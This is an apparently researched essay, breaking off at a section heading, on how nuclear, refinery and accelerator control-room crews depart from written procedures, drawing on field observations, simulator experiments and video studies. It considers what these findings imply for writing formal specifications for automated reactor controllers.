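The crew had ways of coping with interruptions. Once, the foreman asked the reactor operator for information while the operator was reading values from a recorder. The operator finished the readings, went back to the procedure, turned to the right page and only then replied. Carvalho and colleagues interpret this as reaching a safe stopping point before switching tasks, since someone who breaks off in the middle of a checklist may resume in the wrong place. They add that crew members judge how urgent a colleague's request is from signs such as tone of voice and posture.

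### A boiler, a pump and a power increase

After a reactor shuts down, the plant needs steam from an auxiliary boiler. Maintenance staff had been working on boiler 1, and at the shift change the departing foreman reported that they had finished and were testing it. He trailed off before confirming when it would be ready. Two hours later the arriving foreman said the boiler was "theoretically" available. The panel operator, an unlicensed member of the crew, said he would start warming it up. A moment later he said he would instead start boiler 2, the backup, which the previous shift had not tested.

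The operator had heard from colleagues in the plant about a scaffold next to boiler 1, and doubted that the boiler was really ready. Boiler 2 then failed to start. The supervisor sent the operator to look at the scaffold. The operator came back half an hour later and reported that it was there to hold up some tubes and was no reason not to use boiler 1.

Maintenance staff had closed the work permit for boiler 1, correctly indicating that it was available. A controller that assumed a closed permit meant an available boiler would have done better that night than the experienced crew. But the operator's doubt was reasonable, because a scaffold can mean that people are still working, and a closed permit can be wrong. A specification writer could therefore ask what the controller should check, besides the permit, before it starts a boiler.

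A second crew had to decide whether to skip a precaution. They were preparing to test the primary circuit for leaks, and the procedure required them to disconnect a pump from its electricity supply. They had already switched the pump off, and its outlet valve was closed and locked. If they disconnected the pump, they would have to test it again afterwards, which would take about eight hours. The plant had tested it the day before, and the task plan left no time to repeat the test.

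The foreman asked whether the double block was necessary or whether "there is something else involved". The crew discussed this for about 20 minutes, looked at the engineering diagrams and decided to leave the pump connected. Carvalho and colleagues point out that specialists in different organisations had written the operation manual, the test procedure and the task plan at different times, but the crew had to make all three fit together.

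The crew were right that a locked valve stops water flowing through the pump, but nuclear designers add second barriers in case the first one fails. In a model where locked valves never leak, any second barrier will look unnecessary. An automated planner using such a model could reach the crew's conclusion in far less than 20 minutes, but the conclusion would be no better justified.

In the third incident the crew did something that no document covered. They were raising the reactor's power and had reached 12.5 per cent when a value in the limitation system, part of the plant's automatic controls, stuck at 12.5 instead of moving to 17.5. It then jumped to 28 and oscillated. The reactor operator commented that you could see this only if you happened to be passing by. He halted the power increase, told the supervisor and phoned an instrument technician.

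The technician recognised the pattern. The value depended partly on a signal for the flow of feedwater, the water that the plant turns into steam, and at very low flow small variations can produce false signals. Increasing the flow would solve the problem but required more power, and the crew had stopped raising the power because of the oscillation. The technician suggested raising it by 5 per cent to see whether that would be enough. The supervisor agreed, and it worked.

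Suppose an engineer had turned the reactor operator's caution into a rule for an AI controller:

**G** ( value oscillating → ¬raise power )

If the oscillation lasts as long as the flow is low, and the flow rises only with the power, the controller will keep the reactor at 12.5 per cent power indefinitely. A consistency check would not detect this, because staying at that level breaks no rule. The engineer would discover the problem only if R also required the reactor to reach full power at some point. Such requirements are easy to forget in a safety specification, because a controller that does nothing often looks safe.

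Raising the power "to see if" a fault goes away is still an experiment on a 1,300-megawatt reactor. The crew had a plausible diagnosis, but it came from one phone call. If the value had been oscillating for another reason, raising the power could have made things worse, and the published account gives no indication of how the crew would have known.

### What to do and why

In all five incidents in the real control room, the outcome depended on something the crew had to find out or guess. In the leak test and the instrument tests, this was the reason for a rule. Carvalho and colleagues argue that procedures tell operators what to do but not why, so operators have to work out the reasons themselves. This adds to the mental effort that procedures are supposed to reduce. A busy crew may cut the reasoning short, as the supervisor did with the instrument tests.

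The leak test shows how much can depend on the reason. Here are two possible versions of the requirement behind the instruction:

| Requirement | With the pump off and connected, and the valve locked |
|---|---|
| **G** ( leak test → ¬flow through pump ) | The crew meets it, provided the valve holds. |
| **G** ( leak test → ¬pump connected ) | The crew breaks it. |

The crew acted as if only the first formula mattered, although the written step corresponded to the second. If the procedure's writer wanted to prevent flow, the locked valve did so equally well, as long as it held. If the writer wanted to protect someone working on the pump from electric shock, to take an invented reason, the locked valve was irrelevant. An engineer who formalised the procedure word for word would write the second formula, which is safe in either case but would lose eight hours. An engineer who formalised what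 this crew did would write the first, which might be wrong because the step may have had a purpose other than preventing flow.

Carvalho and colleagues recommend writing rules whose reasons operators can understand. The IAEA's advice to keep assumptions in separate documents makes that harder, unless operators have those documents to hand. A more basic obstacle at this plant was that the procedures were not in the operators' native language. The researchers' proposed changes include more work on the procedures, starting with translating them. Some of the guesswork may therefore have been due to language, and operators at a plant with clearer documents might guess less.

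Knowing the reason for a check is sometimes not enough to make operators perform it. When the simulator instructor explained why the crew should have checked the graph before lowering the pressure, the operators, who understood the physics, saw the point at once. They replied, in stronger language, that they would be in serious trouble if they did not follow the procedures. Their employer trained them to follow the written steps and held them responsible if they did not.

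Carvalho and colleagues believe that this fear also keeps useful knowledge out of the documents. Operators do not formally discuss some of their shortcuts and tricks with the organisation, and pass them on only when the same situation comes up again. If the interlock had blocked the cooling circuit in the middle of a shift, with a different crew on duty, perhaps nobody in the room would have known the trick with the spray.

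### Steelworks, refineries and an accelerator

Operators in other industries also depend on unwritten cues, though the cues differ. According to Kluge, operators can see least of the process in nuclear plants, more in petrochemical refineries, and more still in steelworks. Steelworks operators can watch the molten metal being cast and hear parts of the plant. The control room window at one German refinery lets operators see the weather and allow for its effects in advance, although it does not face the process. An engineer listing the controller's inputs could easily leave out the view from a window.

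Kluge also describes field operators, who walk around the plant, as human sensors. They check whether the instruments are correct, take samples and look for early signs of trouble. A formal specification usually refers to the pressure or the level as if it were directly available to the controller, which in practice receives only an instrument's reading. People can trust that reading partly because somebody goes out to check it. A company that automated the control room and then cut the number of field operators could make an environment assumption false without changing any equipment. Kluge's chapter draws on other people's research and on visits to control rooms, and it does not measure how often such checks reveal a faulty instrument.

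Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, is replacing the control system of its accelerators. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) sets out design rules for the new screens, based partly on interviews with staff. The operators respond to alarms and tune the particle beam, making corrections as they judge necessary to keep losses low. Which graphs they watch depends on the state of the machines. As in the nuclear plant, much of this work depends on knowing what deserves attention at the moment.

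The first round of interviews covered the main control room operators, and the second covered specialists on particular machines, engineers and physicists. Operators call in the specialists when they cannot make a repair themselves, and the specialists may need different information to diagnose the same fault. The nuclear crew with the oscillating value also solved its problem with knowledge it got by phone, which an engineer who interviewed only the people in the control room would have missed.

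The two workplaces finish their designs differently. The nuclear crew had to reach inside an alarm rack to silence a buzzer. At Fermilab, most of the applications that staff use to monitor and control the accelerators are written in-house. Hill and colleagues want to prevent needless differences between these applications, but they also recommend continuously collecting feedback from operators and giving them a way to request changes. Such a process could turn an operator's private adjustment into a documented part of the system.

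The Fermilab guide is weaker evidence about workarounds than the nuclear studies because it came from screen design work, which was not meant to compare written procedures with what operators do. Together, these sources suggest that operators in control rooms commonly rely on unrecorded knowledge of the situation. But the direct evidence of crews departing from their documents comes mainly from the one nuclear plant that Carvalho and colleagues studied.

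### How much the observations can support

Eleven operators or five crews are enough to show that a practice exists, but far too few to show how common it is. In the crews that Carvalho and colleagues observed, the supervisors and foremen had more than ten years' experience, while some of the reactor operators had a year and a half. The researchers saw only one crew carry out each phase of work in the real control room, so they cannot separate the habits of a crew from the demands of the task. The plant had old instruments, foreign-language procedures and 12-hour shifts, any of which might have encouraged improvisation.

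The selection method makes improvisation look more frequent than it was. Carvalho and colleagues searched for events in which crews diverged from what the organisation prescribed, then ranked them by importance. The results therefore leave out long stretches of ordinary work, in which the foreman read out a step and an operator carried it out. The researchers acknowledge that coordinated work based on the procedures is normal.

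Being watched probably had the opposite effect, since people with a recorder in their pocket and an analyst beside them are likely to behave more correctly than usual. These crews still swore, joked about cheating the automatic system and switched off an alarm buzzer. But they may have avoided their more doubtful shortcuts while they were observed, because practices that Shorrock would call taboo are the ones people are most likely to avoid in front of a stranger.

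The reasons recorded for the crews' actions also need some caution. The analysts noted the goal of each action, the reason for it and the alternatives. They reported that they often had to infer the reasons and mostly had to infer the alternatives. An engineer who used one of these reasons in a specification might therefore be formalising a researcher's guess at how an operator had interpreted the procedure writer's intent.

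Carvalho and colleagues conclude that departures from procedure endanger safety only when operators understand the situation poorly. This is hard to test because observers tend to infer good understanding from a good outcome. The crew that used the spray succeeded, and the researchers judged its picture of the plant adequate. They judged the picture inadequate for the crew that allowed the instrument tests and had trouble. The researchers warn that accident investigators suffer from hindsight, but their own judgments are open to the same bias. The skipped pump disconnection is even harder to judge, because a missing second barrier does no visible harm until the first one fails.

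A few successes are also very weak evidence about rare failures. If a trick has worked ten times out of ten, and each use has the same independent chance of failing, the record is still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about one in four. To support a claim that the trick works with a probability of at least 0.9999, the plant would need about 30,000 uses without a failure. No operator has handled an unusual fault during a shutdown that many times, so past success cannot justify a probability as high as a formal specification may require.

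None of these studies measured how often a workaround left a plant safer than the written procedure would have. That would require a count of every use, including the uneventful ones, and an estimate of what would have happened if the crew had followed the procedure. Such an estimate is seldom possible in a working plant, because once a crew sprays the circuit to lower the pressure, nobody can observe what would have happened without the spray.

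## Simulator experiments on strict and flexible use of procedures

A full-scope simulator reproduces a whole control room, and a computer model of the plant drives the instruments and responds to what the operators do. Instructors can give the same fault to several crews and compare those that depart from the procedure with those that follow it. Because the instructors chose the fault, they know whether a crew has diagnosed it correctly, whereas observers in a working plant often have to guess.

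The emergency procedures at most American-designed plants work like a flow chart. In *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, Massaiu (2016) explains that operators read an instrument, compare it with a stated value and take the branch that matches. They should be able to make the plant safe without working out what has gone wrong. To test whether departing from the procedures helps, researchers need an emergency in which the flow chart leads operators to unhelpful steps.

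### An emergency that the steps do not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis ran simulated emergencies for the NRC on the training simulators of two American plants (*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, 1994). Up to 11 crews from each plant took part, some regular shift crews and others made up of licensed office staff. Each plant ran its own version of two emergencies, and the researchers analysed 38 runs. Roth and Mumaw later took part in the Canadian field studies.

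One emergency began with a leak of high-pressure cooling water from the reactor into a low-pressure system that removes heat after shutdown. The extra pressure opened a relief valve, which sent water into a tank inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and the tank burst. The instruments showed radiation in the containment and falling reactor pressure, much as if a pipe had broken there. The flow chart therefore led crews to the procedure for a leak inside the containment, although the low-pressure system was about to break in a different building.

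At Plant 1, a later step in that procedure required the crew to find and stop the leak but gave no instructions for doing so. Plant 2's procedure had a branch to the right instructions, for crews to take if they saw radiation in the neighbouring building. The researchers timed the leak so that this radiation would normally appear after the crew had passed the branch. Only one of the nine crews saw the radiation on reaching the branch. Six got there too early, and two had already left for another procedure.

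Plant 1's procedures lacked a branch like Plant 2's, which the latest industry guidelines included. The runs at Plant 2 suggest that adding the branch would not have been enough, because a single check can come at the wrong moment. A controller might do better if it kept checking for radiation after passing the branch.

### How the crews filled the gaps

Eight of the 11 crews at Plant 1 found a plausible explanation that covered all the symptoms. One of these crews had missed the first alarm from the low-pressure system. The crew studied the plant diagrams to see what could be feeding the burst tank, closed one suspected path and saw no improvement. They then went through the alarm printout and found the missed alarm.

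One possible remedy was to close a valve that normally stays open, which would take part of an emergency cooling system out of service. Of the ten crews that considered this, six closed the valve straight away and four waited, three of them because no procedure told them to close it. Roth and colleagues found that before taking an unlisted action, crews weighed whether the plant needed the system or soon would, whether they could reverse the action, whether something else could do the system's job, and whether any procedure covered the action. An engineer could turn each of these into a condition that a controller must satisfy before it does anything the procedure doesn't list.

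Crews also had to interpret steps that looked simple. One step asked whether the pressure in the steam generators, where reactor heat boils water, was "stable or increasing". If not, the crew had to return to the start of the procedure. The purpose was to detect a break in the steam or feedwater pipes. But steam pressure also falls when operators are deliberately cooling the plant, and their training told them to count such a fall as "stable". Nine of the 12 crews that reached this step with falling pressure did so. An engineer could formalise the step in at least three ways:

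| Version of the rule | Return to the start if |
|---|---|
| Literal | The steam pressure is falling. |
| With an exception for cooling | The steam pressure is falling and nobody is cooling the plant. |
| According to its purpose | The steam pressure is falling faster than the cooling can explain. |

The literal rule sends the controller back unnecessarily. The exception fixes that but would make the controller miss a real break during a cooldown. The third rule serves the step's purpose, but the controller would need a model accurate enough to predict how fast the pressure should fall.

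One crew at Plant 2 got caught in a loop:

1. The leak procedure asked whether the reactor pressure was steady or rising. It was rising slightly, so the crew moved to the procedure for ending emergency water injection.
2. That procedure told the crew to switch off all but one of the pumps adding water. The pressure fell.
3. The next check found falling pressure and sent the crew back to the start of the leak procedure.
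4. The crew switched the pumps on again, and the pressure rose.

The pumps were only just keeping up with the leak, so this could have gone on indefinitely. The technical advisor noticed on the second round and suggested leaving the pumps off, so that the pressure would be falling at the first check and the procedure would continue towards cooling the plant down. An expert on the guidelines later said it would have been better to restart the pumps and ignore the branch, which, like the advisor's suggestion, departs from a written step.

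A controller stuck in this loop, like the one that would never raise the reactor's power, would not break any rule about individual steps. A model checker could find the loop if somebody had written the requirement **F**(cooldown started) and the plant model included a leak of about this size.

Another crew found a mistake in the procedure. At one step, operators had to check whether radiation was high in any of the steam lines. The answer "no" led to the procedure for a broken steam generator tube, even though a broken tube would normally cause high radiation. The operator reading the procedure told the shift supervisor that the crew should not switch to the broken-tube procedure, and the supervisor agreed. Before the plant corrected the wording, a controller that followed the text exactly would have treated every normal reading at that step as a sign of a broken tube.

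Working outside the procedure took time. Crews that stopped at a step while everyone looked for the leak took an average of 52 minutes to reach the procedure for cooling the plant down. Crews in which some members looked for the leak while the others continued with the steps took an average of 33 minutes. A controller could diagnose and carry out steps at the same time, so this trade-off would not apply to it.

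### A departure that was right for five crews and wrong for two

In the other emergency, the steam generators lost their supply of water and could no longer cool the reactor. While trying to restore cooling, crews had to open and then close a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system. The valve kept leaking, although its indicator read closed. The leak was hard to spot because the crews' attempts to restore cooling also made the reactor pressure fall.

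At Plant 2, crews restored the water supply by an unusual route. The flow chart then returned them to an earlier procedure, which assumed the normal route and included a step to close the valves that the new supply was flowing through. All eight crews that went through this procedure left the valves open. The guidelines' user guide warns that operators may need judgement here to avoid undoing a critical step. An engineer who formalised the procedure without reading the user guide would have built a controller that restored the water supply and then shut it off.

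The same procedure required crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch (about 126 bar). Seven crews reached that step with the pressure below that limit, and all seven decided against injection because they thought the cooling explained the low pressure. Five were right, but in the other two runs the relief valve was still leaking and the reactor was losing water. One of those two crews started injection later, when the reactor met another written criterion. The other had not found the leak when the run ended, but most of its members knew the scenario in advance and were leaving the diagnosis to one operator.

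Following the written instruction could also be a mistake. Another crew started injection because the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates reactor pressure, had fallen below 4 per cent. There was no leak, and unnecessary injection could have delayed the recovery or cut off the steam generators' water again. Neither strict compliance nor readiness to depart from the procedure was enough for the right decision, because the crew also had to tell a leak from a cooldown.

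At Plant 1, crews were sometimes stricter than the procedure required. A written caution allowed them to start injection themselves if conditions "degrade", but six of the eight crews said afterwards that they thought they had to wait for an explicit criterion. Some took this to mean waiting until the water level in the reactor vessel fell below 40 per cent. At Plant 2, some crews thought a pressuriser level below 17 per cent was bad enough to consider injection. Trained operators did not agree on what "degrade" meant, but a formal specification needs one threshold.

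About one crew in ten misread the fault. Roth and colleagues say that crews following the procedures by rote would eventually have received instructions that prevented severe core damage. But by then the reactor would have lost a large amount of cooling water in the leak scenario, and the vessel level would have fallen below 40 per cent in Plant 1's version of the other emergency.

### Palo Verde and the Halden crews

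The same problem had already arisen in a real event on 14 March 1993, when a steam generator tube broke at unit 2 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. Radioactive reactor water leaks through such a break, so the flow chart tells crews to look for a radiation alarm. The crew reached that check twice while the alarm was off. Their training had stressed strict compliance, which reinforced their decision not to repeat the check. They eventually realised what had happened and, on their own initiative, entered another procedure that gave them another chance to diagnose the break. By then the radiation monitors were showing the leak, and the crew brought the plant to a safe state.

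Researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway based a simulator scenario on this event. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiment, in which real crews handled a simple and a complex version of a broken tube. It tested methods for predicting operator error, not whether departures from procedures help. Massaiu, who worked at Halden, later reviewed this experiment and two others there for evidence about departures.

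Fourteen crews from one Swedish plant took part. In the complex version, nine crews entered the tube-rupture procedure although the written condition for doing so had not been met. Many analysts had predicted that crews would follow the steps strictly. In this and another complex scenario, most crews that made their own decisions succeeded, while those that followed the text strictly failed. Failure usually meant exceeding a time limit set by the experimenters, so it doesn't imply damage to the simulated reactor.

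Some specialists attributed the result to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. Halden then invited five crews from three American plants, where strict compliance was the norm. One scenario again involved a leak that the written steps could not isolate. Massaiu lists 13 things that crews did without an instruction to do so, such as sending someone to inspect the pipes, consulting diagrams and trying a valve again. The table below shows how many of these each crew did, alongside its results in a separate scenario in which the steam generators could no longer cool the reactor.

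| Crew | Plant | Unprompted activities in the leak scenario (of 13) | Minutes cooling by high-pressure injection | Problems from the accumulators (emergency water tanks) | Reactor cooled too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 57 | No | No |
| 2 | A | 11 | 96 | Yes | No |
| 3 | A | 3 | 137 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | B | 1 | 118 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | C | 11 | 73 | No | No |

Massaiu says two of the five crews made no attempt to find and isolate the leak beyond the procedure. These must be crews 3 and 4, although crew 3 retried some valves. Crew 3 came from the same plant as two of the most active crews, so plant policy alone cannot explain the difference.

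The stricter crews also had trouble with simpler matters. One crew wanted to switch off some heaters that were working against it, and searched back and forth through the procedures for a step that would justify this. Other crews simply switched them off. In a scenario with broken tubes in two steam generators, following the text literally meant isolating only one. Staff in the plant phoned another crew and asked it to open sampling valves so that they could measure radiation. The crew waited for the condition written in the procedure, forgot about the request and never opened the valves. Massaiu reports that stricter crews had more delays, smaller safety margins and avoidable releases outside the plant. They were not consistently faster or slower than the others at completing the main actions.

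The third experiment, with six crews from the same Swedish plant, counted every deliberate action that the current step did not call for. About 60 per cent had good consequences for the plant. Massaiu does not report how many of the rest did harm and how many made no difference, nor does he list the harmful ones. He attributes the poor decisions to a lack of engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves, including how heat moves through it. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour of an emergency, when the procedures are most detailed. After that, crews need their own judgement more often.

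A success rate of 60 per cent would be unacceptable for a controller allowed to act outside its procedures. The figure is also hard to interpret because the count included actions that a crew took before the procedure called for them. Taking the next step a few minutes early is a much smaller departure than inventing a new remedy.

### Do stricter crews do worse because they are strict?

The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers chose faults that literal compliance would handle badly. Massaiu acknowledges this about the American crews' scenarios. The results give some evidence of how departures work when the procedure doesn't fit, but they don't measure how often procedures don't fit. If that happens in one emergency in a hundred, a habit of departing from procedures could do more harm in the other 99 than it prevents in the one.

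Massaiu cites reviews of significant events at nuclear plants. Most of these events involved conditions that operators did not expect or that procedures did not cover. But events tend to become significant when something unusual happens, so the reviews leave out many disturbances that crews handled by following the procedures.

Low skill may also make crews follow procedures more strictly. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. The poor results of crews 3 and 4 could then reflect a lack of skill, and telling them to be more flexible might only have led to worse decisions. The third experiment offers some evidence against this, because the number of departures from procedure did not correlate with a crew's overall performance, although the share of departures that succeeded showed a medium correlation. With only six crews,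 however, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so neither result is very informative.

The American comparison is just as small. Crews 3 and 4 spent the longest cooling by injection, but if strictness had no effect, two particular crews out of five would take the last two places one time in ten. The crews in these experiments were strict or flexible by habit. Researchers could learn more by assigning crews at random to strict or flexible rules and including emergencies that the procedures handle well.

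Crews may also behave differently when no real reactor is at risk. Roth and colleagues told their crews to act as they would in the plant and assured them that nobody was evaluating them. That assurance might make crews bolder, although one operator still worried about getting into trouble for not following "the letter of the law".

It is also unclear how well results from one country apply in another. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports a concern that the behaviour of European crews at Halden might not be a good guide to that of American crews. The new study, run on an American plant's simulator, largely confirmed the earlier findings, but those findings concerned methods of predicting error, not the value of departing from procedures.

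### Computerised procedures and machine diagnosis

Operators still have to interpret procedures when they are shown on a screen. Massaiu cites a 1997 study by Jeffroy and Charron at a French simulator with computerised procedures, where operators interpreted even steps that looked simple and kept some independence. Roth and colleagues found that crews using paper procedures looked ahead, went back and read several procedures side by side. They recommended that computerised versions make this easy. A system that displays one step at a time could make it harder for a crew to notice that it is repeating the same steps in a loop.

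An earlier part of the same project compared crews with an AI program, the Cognitive Environment Simulation, on two versions of the leak into the low-pressure system. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. But it did not have to carry out the emergency procedures, while the crews did most of their diagnosis when the procedure steps left them time. Also, each version had only one crew of two training instructors.

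Software from the early 1990s is weak evidence of what current AI could do, but the result suggests that AI could be useful without being given control. It could look for an explanation of the symptoms while the crew continues with the steps. Its advice might help with the gaps in engineering knowledge that Massaiu blames for poor decisions. It could also make a crew more confident in a wrong diagnosis, so this use would need its own experiments.

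### Three views of compliance

Roth and colleagues describe three views of what emergency procedures are for, which Massaiu develops further. They lead to different designs for a controller that takes over the procedures:

| What procedures should do | Response when operators depart from them | Design of a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every contingency in detail | Rewrite the procedures | It carries out the steps, and engineers add new ones whenever they find a gap. |
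| Prevent core damage, even if the response is not the best one | Retrain operators to comply more closely | It carries out the steps literally, and its safety requirement covers only core damage. |
| Guide operators who understand their purpose | Train operators to make better decisions | It works towards the purpose of each step within fixed limits, or a person takes over when the steps do not fit. |

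Rewriting a procedure can fix a known gap, such as the missing branch at Plant 1. Plant 2's procedure already had that branch, but the timing of the leak made it ineffective. Roth and colleagues doubt that writers can anticipate every such sequence of events. Automated search could examine far more sequences than a writer can, but only for faults that somebody has included in the model.

A merely adequate response has some appeal as a goal for a controller, because preventing core damage is a clearer requirement than responding well to everything. But the procedures earned their safety record with people carrying them out. Crews skipped the step that would have cut off their water, got out of the loop in the procedure and noticed the wrong branch. A controller that followed the text exactly would not make these corrections, so a good record with human crews does not show that the text is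 safe on its own. Engineers would have to prove that separately, with the purpose of each step written as a requirement.

Massaiu thinks the view that procedures need informed operators best describes what happens in emergencies, but warns that not every crew has the necessary engineering knowledge. A controller built on this view would choose its own actions, so missing prohibitions would again be a problem.

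A more cautious controller would follow the written steps but stop and call a person if it detected a loop or if the next step would undo something it had just done. Engineers could define both conditions formally. But that person would have to take over in an emergency that the procedures do not fit. Massaiu argues that strict compliance already weakens operators' ability to make such decisions, and operators who mostly watched a controller would get even less practice.

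## Step-by-step comparisons and interviews in process plants

The simulator experiments used emergencies that the procedures handled badly, so they cannot show how often workers depart from procedures on an ordinary day. To measure that, researchers have to film the job and compare the film with the procedure step by step. A group at Texas A&M University has done most of this work, in petrochemical plants and in a training facility. It has also interviewed about 130 workers and managers about how people use procedures and why they depart from them.

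### Deciding whether a step matches

Ashraf, Son and colleagues (2021), in *Navigating operating procedures in everyday work in a petrochemical facility*, introduced three checks for each written step. "Skip" covers whether the worker did the step, "Order" whether it came at the written point in the sequence, and "Action" whether the worker did it in the written way. Work-as-done matches work-as-imagined if the step passes all three checks and differs from it if the step fails any.

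The group had already tried two other schemes. Neville, Quddus and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Procedure Adherence Under Training Conditions in High Risk Industrial Operations*, divided differences into seven types, including struggling with a step and needing help. Ade, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Procedure Performance using Abstraction Hierarchy*, used four labels for all steps. The same behaviour can get quite different treatment:

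| What the worker does | Neville and colleagues | Ade and colleagues | Ashraf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a step out | Not completed | Non-compliance | Skip |
| Does it correctly but out of order | Out of order | Adaptation | Order |
| Does it in a different way | Incorrectly executed | No separate label | Action |
| Does it correctly with help | Required assistance | Performed with issues | No difference |
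| Adds a step | No label | No label | Skip, in the 2026 version |

Ade and colleagues count both compliance and adaptation as success. If a worker does 14 of 20 steps as written, does four out of order and leaves out two, the success rate is 90 per cent under their scheme and the deviation rate is 30 per cent under the three checks. A deviation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which scheme produced it.

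Grouping omissions with additions makes the results harder to use in writing a specification, because an omitted step may be unnecessary, while an added step may be one that the document should include. An added step also matches no written step, so it is unclear how to count it in a percentage of written steps.

### Flushing a column

The three checks locate a difference but do not show whether it matters. In *Performance Analysis Technique* (2026), Ashraf, Jei and colleagues try to judge this by linking each step to the goals it serves.

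Their example comes from a training replica of an offshore oil platform, where a vessel separates the fluid from a well into gas, water and oil. Workers regularly flush a column attached to the vessel so that the plant displays the fluid levels correctly. The written procedure has 16 steps. The worker asks the control room to switch the level control to manual, closes two valves to isolate the column, drains it into a bucket and opens a vent to let out the gas. The worker then closes the vent and drain, reopens the two valves, checks that the column refills, and empties the bucket into a tank.

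The analysis has five stages:

1. The analysts turn the procedure into a tree of tasks and subtasks, with help from expert interviews and observation. "Open the vent", for example, becomes finding the valve, turning it slowly and checking that the remaining fluid comes out.
2. They apply the three checks to video from a camera on the worker's hard hat, and draw a second tree of what the worker did.
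3. They draw a hierarchy of goals. At the top are safe operation, good products and efficient separation. Below these come the purpose of the flushing, then tasks such as isolating the column, and finally the individual steps.
4. They attach the second tree to the bottom of the hierarchy and mark the steps that differed.
5. They trace each marked step upwards to see whether the difference prevented the worker from meeting a goal.

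The worker closed the two isolating valves in reverse order, which Ashraf and colleagues judge acceptable because the column was isolated either way. The worker also opened the vent valve quickly instead of slowly, which they judge unacceptable because a sudden release of gas could injure the worker or damage the relief valve. The video did not show anyone emptying the bucket, so the coders marked that step as skipped, although somebody may have done it off camera. The job ended without incident, so an analyst who looked only at the outcome would have had no reason to judge the valve order and the fast venting differently.

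The finding about the two valves could improve a specification. An engineer who copied the procedure would require one valve to close before the other. The purpose of isolating the column suggests a weaker rule:

**G** ( drain open → upper valve closed ∧ lower valve closed )

Both the written order and the worker's order satisfy it. But the diagram contains no pressures or flows, so it could not show a physical reason for closing one valve first. Ashraf and colleagues recommend allowing either order in the procedure only if this is safe in other situations too.

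The analysts' verdict on the vent also depended on what they already knew. Opening it fast met the immediate goals of the step and the task, and failed only the general goal of safe operation. Analysts who did not know that a sudden release of gas is dangerous would have passed it. The technique gives experts an orderly way to record such knowledge but does not supply it. A controller would also need a numerical maximum for the opening speed, which "slowly" does not give.

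The fast opening may not be typical of work on a real platform. Ade and colleagues describe what appears to be the same training facility, which uses vegetable oil, water and air in place of crude oil and gas. A worker who knows the gas is air has less reason to open the valve slowly.

### A third of the steps

The group's main measurement comes from a working plant, where Ashraf, Peres and Sasangohar (2026), in *Towards a Worker-Centered Framework for Categorizing Procedural Adaptations*, studied operators who transferred chemicals between storage tanks and rail cars or trucks. In autumn 2019, 14 operators at two sites wore cameras while they carried out 40 procedures with 1,422 steps. The operators completed every task, but 32.9 per cent of the steps, or about 12 in each procedure, differed from the written procedure. About 15 per cent of all steps were out of order, 10 per cent involved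 a different action, and 8 per cent were coded as Skip.

Supervisors, experienced operators and procedure writers then looked at examples and explained them. The researchers turned three recurring themes in the explanations into categories, which they checked in interviews with four more operators. "Routine" adaptations are the way everyone does the job. "Efficiency" adaptations save time, as when an operator inspects the next rail car while the current one fills. "Safety" adaptations add a check or other precaution. *Investigating a new classification* (2022), by the same three researchers, had also proposed a way to classify workers' reasons.

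One of the four operators preferred to inspect the bottom of a rail car before starting to load it. The bottom hatches are sometimes broken, and there may be old product, dirt or water inside. An operator who inspects only the top before loading may discover this after the new chemical has started to flow. In a specification, this practice would become a prohibition:

**G** ( loading → bottom inspected )

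An engineer who saw only the code "Order" would know that the sequence had changed but not that one sequence protects against contamination.

The categories describe what people think an adaptation is for. Ashraf and colleagues define efficiency adaptations as ones that maintain safety, but their evidence is the explanations people gave and the fact that the operators finished their tasks. Nobody tested how each change affected risk. A worker who opened a vent quickly to save time might well describe it as working smarter.

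The figure of 32.9 per cent is also inexact because it depends on the coders' judgement. Three coders examined every step separately, and all three agreed on 75 per cent of the steps. That is far better than the 31 per cent or so expected if they had assigned labels at random in the proportions they eventually found. But they had to settle about 355 steps by discussion, and they found only about 468 steps that differed from the procedure. Slightly stricter or more lenient coders could have reached a noticeably different rate.

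### Reasons for departing from procedures

For *Investigating written procedures in process safety* (2018), Sasangohar, Peres and colleagues interviewed 72 people at nine sites belonging to five companies. The interviewees included process operators, instrument technicians, mechanics, crane operators and trainers, at refineries, chemical plants, drilling operations and an electricity company. About half complained of outdated procedures, and about half complained of too much information. One had a 50-page procedure that could have been 10 pages. Rain and protective gloves made paper procedures hard to use.

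About a third described people leaving procedures uncorrected because they did not know how to get them changed or relied on their own experience. Corrections took from a few days to three years. One worker submitted four procedures and waited almost a year. By then the text was no longer what the worker had written, "and yet seven people approved of it".

These companies had let researchers in, and some had supplied lists of people to interview. To reach workers elsewhere, Peres, Smith and Sasangohar (2020), in *Worker-centered investigation of issues with procedural systems*, recruited 20 men through a staffing agency. Of the 18 who said whether they deviated from procedures, 11 said they did and seven said they never did. Of the 16 who explained why they or their colleagues deviated, seven mentioned saving time, six experience, and five broken equipment that made the written step impossible.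 Some said their direct supervisors had pressed them to take shortcuts, which nobody had reported in the group's earlier interviews at company sites.

Peres and colleagues suspect that the men under-reported their own deviations, because only two of the 11 said that their colleagues never deviated. This is weak evidence. Saying that no colleague ever deviates is a much broader claim than saying that you never do, so fewer people would make it even if everyone were honest.

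Many interviewees thought that experienced workers use procedures less, but Neville and colleagues found that experienced workers complied with more steps than inexperienced ones when filmed in a training facility. Both could be true, since someone who has done a job many times at their own plant may still read the instructions when using unfamiliar equipment. The interviews partly support this explanation, as workers often said they paid more attention to procedures for rare tasks.

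Nearly all this evidence comes from one research group. An exception is *Improving the Management and Use of Operating Instructions for Process Safety* (Lindgren, 2022), a qualitative case study of a Swedish process plant. It supports safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that companies should manage procedures flexibly and consult workers about them, rather than simply impose them from above.

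### Where workers and administrators disagree

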